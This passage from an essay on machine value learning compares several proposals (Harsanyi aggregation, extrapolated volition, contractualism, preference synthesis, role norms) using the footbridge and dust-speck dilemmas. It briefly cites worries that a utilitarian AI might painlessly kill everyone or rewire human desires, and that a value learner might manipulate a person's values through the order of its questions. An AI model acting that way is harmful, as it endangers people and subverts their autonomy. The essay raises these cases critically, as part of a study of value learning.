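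The main objection is that the function may faithfully record people's biases. A formula from de Font-Reaulx offers a partial reply. It divides the value of an outcome o into what o is worth in itself, r(o), and the difference o makes to the chances of other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Suppose a woman counts each death as −1 and believes that pushing the man will save the five. The push has an impact of +4, so if she refuses, she must count something else about it as worse than −4. A researcher could ask how much she would mind shoving a padded stuntman who is in no danger. The impact is now zero, so her answer measures her objection to shoving in itself. If that objection is only −0.5, the learner should look for another reason for her refusal, such as an objection to using someone as a means. If she minds a great deal, the learner still has to decide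 whether her aversion is a value, because the volunteers in the pretend attacks also reacted to acts they knew were harmless.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices they make after longer thought. This may not help much with sacrificial dilemmas. Time pressure did not change people's answers in the large experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, and encouraging philosophers to reflect did not reduce the effect of the order in which they saw the dilemmas.

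### Correcting the answers toward an impartial total

If Singer and Greene are right about the refusal to push, a machine should discount such reactions and seek the best total outcome, counting everyone equally. It would learn how much each outcome matters to the people it affects and give little weight to their moral judgments. It would push the man off the footbridge, and it would choose the torture over the dust specks if every speck adds the same small harm.

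The usual technical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the machine satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree about the probabilities. Suppose also that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

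Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone.

The theorem does not specify which preferences belong in the sum. If each function measures only a person's own welfare, the sum favors pushing by five lives to one. But suppose ten million people elsewhere each object to the push as strongly as they would object to a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Their objections add up to ten lives, more than the four that the push saves on balance. Armstrong raises a similar problem in *Combining individual preference utility functions*, since many people have preferences about how others behave, including which religion they follow. Leaving out such preferences avoids the problem, but it also excludes most people's objection to pushing from the machine's calculation.

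Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, worry about how an extremely powerful machine would pursue a utilitarian goal. A machine meant to minimize human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one meant to satisfy as many desires as possible might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

A utilitarian can reply that a machine need not make decisions by the same standard we use to judge outcomes. As Gigerenzer's argument for simple rules suggests, a ban on pushing could produce better results than case-by-case calculation if machines often predicted wrongly. But under this defense, the ban should be lifted once the machine's predictions become reliable enough.

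### Extrapolating what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him.

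In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because Fred would reject it if his hatred faded. The man who would use a trap door but refuse to push has a similar conflict between his reaction and his principles. Extrapolation should remove the conflict, but he could end up approving of both acts or rejecting both.

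The AI would need detailed knowledge of people's minds, and Yudkowsky wanted it to track how reliable each extrapolation was. He called unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", and he defined an extrapolation's "distance" by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and consult a programmer, or shut down safely.

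The footbridge case might well be too unpredictable. Many of Railton's students came to approve of pushing, while Thomson, on reflection, came to reject even pulling the switch. The dust-speck case has the same problem, since Yudkowsky and Dagher disagree even though both understand the arithmetic. Yudkowsky at first wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which would favor not pushing. Two days later, he decided that such rules described a pleasant future but did not necessarily belong in the initial procedure, which was meant to find out what people wanted, including whether they wanted a different procedure.

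Muehlhauser and Helm favor extrapolation because it allows moral progress and might make people's values simpler and more consistent. They suggest starting with the brain's model-based system, which forecasts results and might contain a consistent "hidden" utility function that habits prevent people from following. In the footbridge case, a machine that used this function would ignore the stored aversion to pushing.

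However, people might want to keep that aversion, for example because it makes them trustworthy. The model-based system might also lead people to reject using a man as a means, which would help explain why many participants did not approve of the trap door.

The main objections listed in the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* are that such an AI would be very hard to build and that people's values might not converge. Yudkowsky replies to the second that if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. This is a design requirement, and he did not claim to know how to meet it.

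### Learning what people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply their theory of moral shortcuts to machines in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. The machine uses laws, community norms, negotiations and models of people's interests to learn what the people affected would agree to. Like a person, it can simulate a negotiation or reuse a rule.

To choose a method m, the machine maximizes

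E[Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)],

where Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from the arrangement xₘ that the method produces, Π multiplies everyone's gains together, and C is the cost of using the method. Suppose two people are involved. A rule would give each of them a gain of 4 at a cost of 1, for a score of 4 × 4 − 1 = 15. A simulated negotiation would give each a gain of 5 but cost 12, for a score of 13, so the machine should follow the rule. If the stakes double and the costs stay the same, the rule scores 63 and the negotiation 88, so the machine should simulate the negotiation.

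Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models to reason in different ways about 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. In the easy half of the cases, following the rule was right. In the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. When prompted to rely on rules, the models did well only on the easy cases. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but produced much more text. When prompted to choose a method first, they fell in between.

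The experiment shows that prompts can make a model trade effort for accuracy. But the researchers defined the correct answer as the agreement a negotiation would produce, so it is no surprise that simulating a negotiation scored highest. The hard cases also differ importantly from the footbridge case, in which the man gains nothing from being pushed.

The theory's methods can give different answers about whether to push the man off the footbridge. A stored rule may forbid the push, while weighing everyone's welfare equally favors it. Levine and colleagues call equal weighting a reasonable default for some decisions. The outcome of a simulated negotiation depends on whether the negotiators know who will be on the footbridge.

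In the dust-speck case, the outcome also depends on the starting point. If everyone knows their position and nobody can compensate anyone else, negotiation preserves whichever harm is the default, because everyone who would get a speck loses by agreeing to replace the torture with specks, and the victim loses by agreeing to the reverse. Thornley argued that people who did not know their positions might all accept the torture.

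A contractualist could respond by switching to a standard that Levine and colleagues mention, on which an arrangement is right if nobody could reasonably reject it. If we compare complaints one person at a time, the torture victim's is by far the strongest, so the machine should choose the specks. This answer is clear, but it requires accepting the limits on adding up harms that the ladder challenges.

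### Synthesizing partial preferences

Armstrong, who helped prove that behavior alone cannot separate values from errors, has proposed constructing a utility function from partial preferences. These are simple comparisons, such as "it is worse to push him than to let him live", together with the mental model the person uses to make them. The machine would therefore need data on how people picture hypothetical events, as well as on their choices.

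People also have preferences about their preferences. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Armstrong's method sorts all preferences by level and combines them from the top down, revising its own procedure after each level. Suppose a man gives pushing someone a penalty equal to losing six lives, but gives using a trap door a penalty of only three. He also has a higher-level preference that using his muscles shouldn't matter. If the machine sets both penalties at three, it will sacrifice someone by either method to save a net four lives, but if it sets both at six, it will use neither. The higher-level preference rules out treating the acts differently, but the machine needs another rule to choose between three and six.

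The machine faces a similar choice with the dust specks. A person may endorse every step of the ladder, reject the conclusion, and want her judgments to be transitive. The machine cannot satisfy all three preferences, and which it gives up depends on how much weight each one gets.

Critics can therefore object that the designers' rules, rather than the person's values, determine the outcome. Armstrong partly agrees. He calls the process synthesis because he does not think a complete utility function already exists for the machine to discover. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of his proposal, people must likewise supply the right assumptions and synthesis process. He aims only for an adequate function, so he could answer that two reasonable rules may give different results without either being disastrous. This answer is more reassuring for everyday disagreements than for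 a machine that has to decide whether to push someone in front of a trolley.

### Grounding values in emotion and reward

Sotala (2016) objects in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that preferences omit the reasons behind them. Landowners in the United States traditionally owned the air above their land without limit, but after airplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public. A machine that knew only that people supported the traditional rule could not have predicted that they would accept this change.

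Sotala suggests that values are concepts to which the brain has attached good or bad feelings because of past rewards. A learner would find out what a person experiences as rewarding, including food, emotions and moral approval, and then map the feelings attached to her concepts. Some concepts lose their appeal when they no longer lead to the original reward. Others stay attractive or repellent for their own sake, and Sotala calls these intrinsic values.

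By this test, an aversion to pushing that persists when pushing is harmless could count as a value. Greene would take that persistence as a sign that the aversion ignores consequences. In the dust-speck case, the torture provokes a strong feeling and one more speck provokes hardly any, so a machine that relied on these feelings would probably choose the specks.

When a person's feelings conflict, the learner would predict how she might resolve the conflict by thinking about each side. Sotala acknowledges that the order in which she considers the dilemmas could affect the result. He suggests that a machine might use this flexibility to nudge her toward values that are easier to satisfy, if her current values permit it. This is troubling because a machine that controls the order could influence which principles she ends up endorsing. Her permission is a weak safeguard if the order of the machine's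 questions can also influence whether she gives it.

Sotala also concedes that his account would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgments. He presents it as a first version that needs to incorporate dual-process research. Until it does, a machine based on it might overlook the reasoning that leads some people to push the man off the footbridge.

### Norms for particular roles

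Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a machine should follow norms suited to its job rather than take preferences as its target, and that the people it affects should negotiate these norms. Answers to dilemmas could still be useful evidence, but people would need to be asked what a machine in a particular role may do instead of what they prefer. They might let an emergency dispatcher send its only ambulance to five victims instead of one, while forbidding a delivery robot to push anyone in front of a trolley.

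Their ideal personal assistant recognizes that some options may be incomparable. If someone could not decide between the torture and the specks, it would explain the arguments and let that person choose. It would also respect other people's interests, so its user could not simply order it to harm someone.

The approach doesn't need one ranking for every situation, but it postpones the hardest disagreements. Whoever writes the dispatcher's norms still has to decide whether many small harms can outweigh a large one, and a majority might agree on an unjust norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that negotiation gives minorities some protection, for example through a veto. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have the right to refuse. A veto would protect the man on the footbridge, but the five people on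 the track might object that they should have one too.

### Acting without knowing which reading is right

The methods can lead to different acts even if everyone agrees about what people said. The table below applies each method to the two cases.

| Proposal | What the machine learns | Footbridge case | Dust-speck case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated trade-offs | Rates of exchange between considerations | Refuses to push to save five, may push to save more | Specks, if no number of them changes people's answers |
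| Impartial total | Each person's welfare | Pushes | Torture, if every speck adds the same harm |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want on reflection | Leaves the question open if people would not converge | Leaves the question open if people would not converge |
| Contractualism | Agreements and rules that approximate them | Depends on the method and on who knows their position | Depends on the default and on who knows their position |
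| Preference synthesis | Partial preferences and preferences about them | Depends on the rules of synthesis | Depends on the rules of synthesis |
| Emotion and reward | Feelings attached to concepts | Probably refuses | Probably specks |
| Role norms | Standards for the machine's job | Depends on the job | Personal assistant leaves the choice to its user |

A machine could keep several interpretations in mind instead of committing itself to one. Suppose the cost of 6.4 lives for pushing is a genuine value with probability p and otherwise a bias. Pushing to save a net four lives is then worth, on average,

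4 − 6.4p.

This is positive when p is below 0.625. At p = 0.5, pushing is worth 0.8 lives. If the machine could first find out which interpretation is right, it would push half the time, gaining four lives, and otherwise do nothing, for an average gain of two lives. Finding out is worth the difference between two and 0.8, or 1.2 lives.

The best argument for keeping the machine uncertain about how to interpret people's reluctance to push someone is that uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting. It would have to ask people whether they endorse that reluctance, since their answers to more trolley cases could not show which of the two interpretations is right.

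On the footbridge, though, the trolley may arrive before anyone replies. A machine that waits has in effect refused to push, and five people die. Following Yudkowsky's rule of leaving chaotic questions open has the same result. Uncertainty is easier to defend when delay does little harm or the machine can take an intermediate option, such as slowing the trolley.

The machine also needs a way to compare the stakes under each interpretation. The calculation above measures them all in lives, so at p = 0.6 it still favors pushing. To give the interpretations equal influence apart from their probabilities, we could instead scale each one so that its two options differ by the same amount. The machine would then follow the more probable interpretation and refuse to push.

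This choice of scale matters even more with the dust specks. Suppose a machine is almost certain that specks can never outweigh torture, but assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the view that they add up without limit. A billionth of 3^^^3 specks is still an enormous number, so maximizing the average would lead it to choose the torture. Conversely, if breaking an absolute rule against pushing is infinitely bad, even a tiny probability that the rule is correct outweighs any number of lives. Equal scaling avoids both results, but ignores the possibility that one mistake would be much worse than the other.

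### What developers do now

The main methods for training language models use human ratings and written principles, with no explicit utility function over lives and ways of dying. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which replies people will favor, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. The reward model assigns numbers to replies rather than to states of the world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the ratings already express norms for an assistant more than the raters' personal preferences.

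Developers must also choose how to combine ratings from different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the standard method is equivalent to a Borda count, in which each option gets points according to its place in each person's ranking. Suppose five people rank three replies about the footbridge. Three put advice to push first, a balanced discussion second and advice against pushing last. The other two put the discussion first, advice against pushing second and advice to push last. With two points for first place and one for second, the discussion beats advice to push by seven points to six, even though three of the five people ranked advice to push first. A chatbot's cautious answer may therefore reflect how developers combined the ratings as well as what the raters thought.

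Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, starts from a written list of principles. As Levine and colleagues describe it, the model criticizes and revises its own replies using the principles, and developers train it on the revisions. They then train a reward model on further judgments based on the principles. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, the model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. Both methods state principles in words, but developers still use numerical rewards to teach those principles to the model.

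*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks the company's models to remain uncertain between ethical views instead of adopting one theory. It relies mostly on their judgment but sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits apply to the models' own acts and do not require them to minimize such acts by others. They resemble a rule against pushing anyone, even to stop two other people from each pushing someone.
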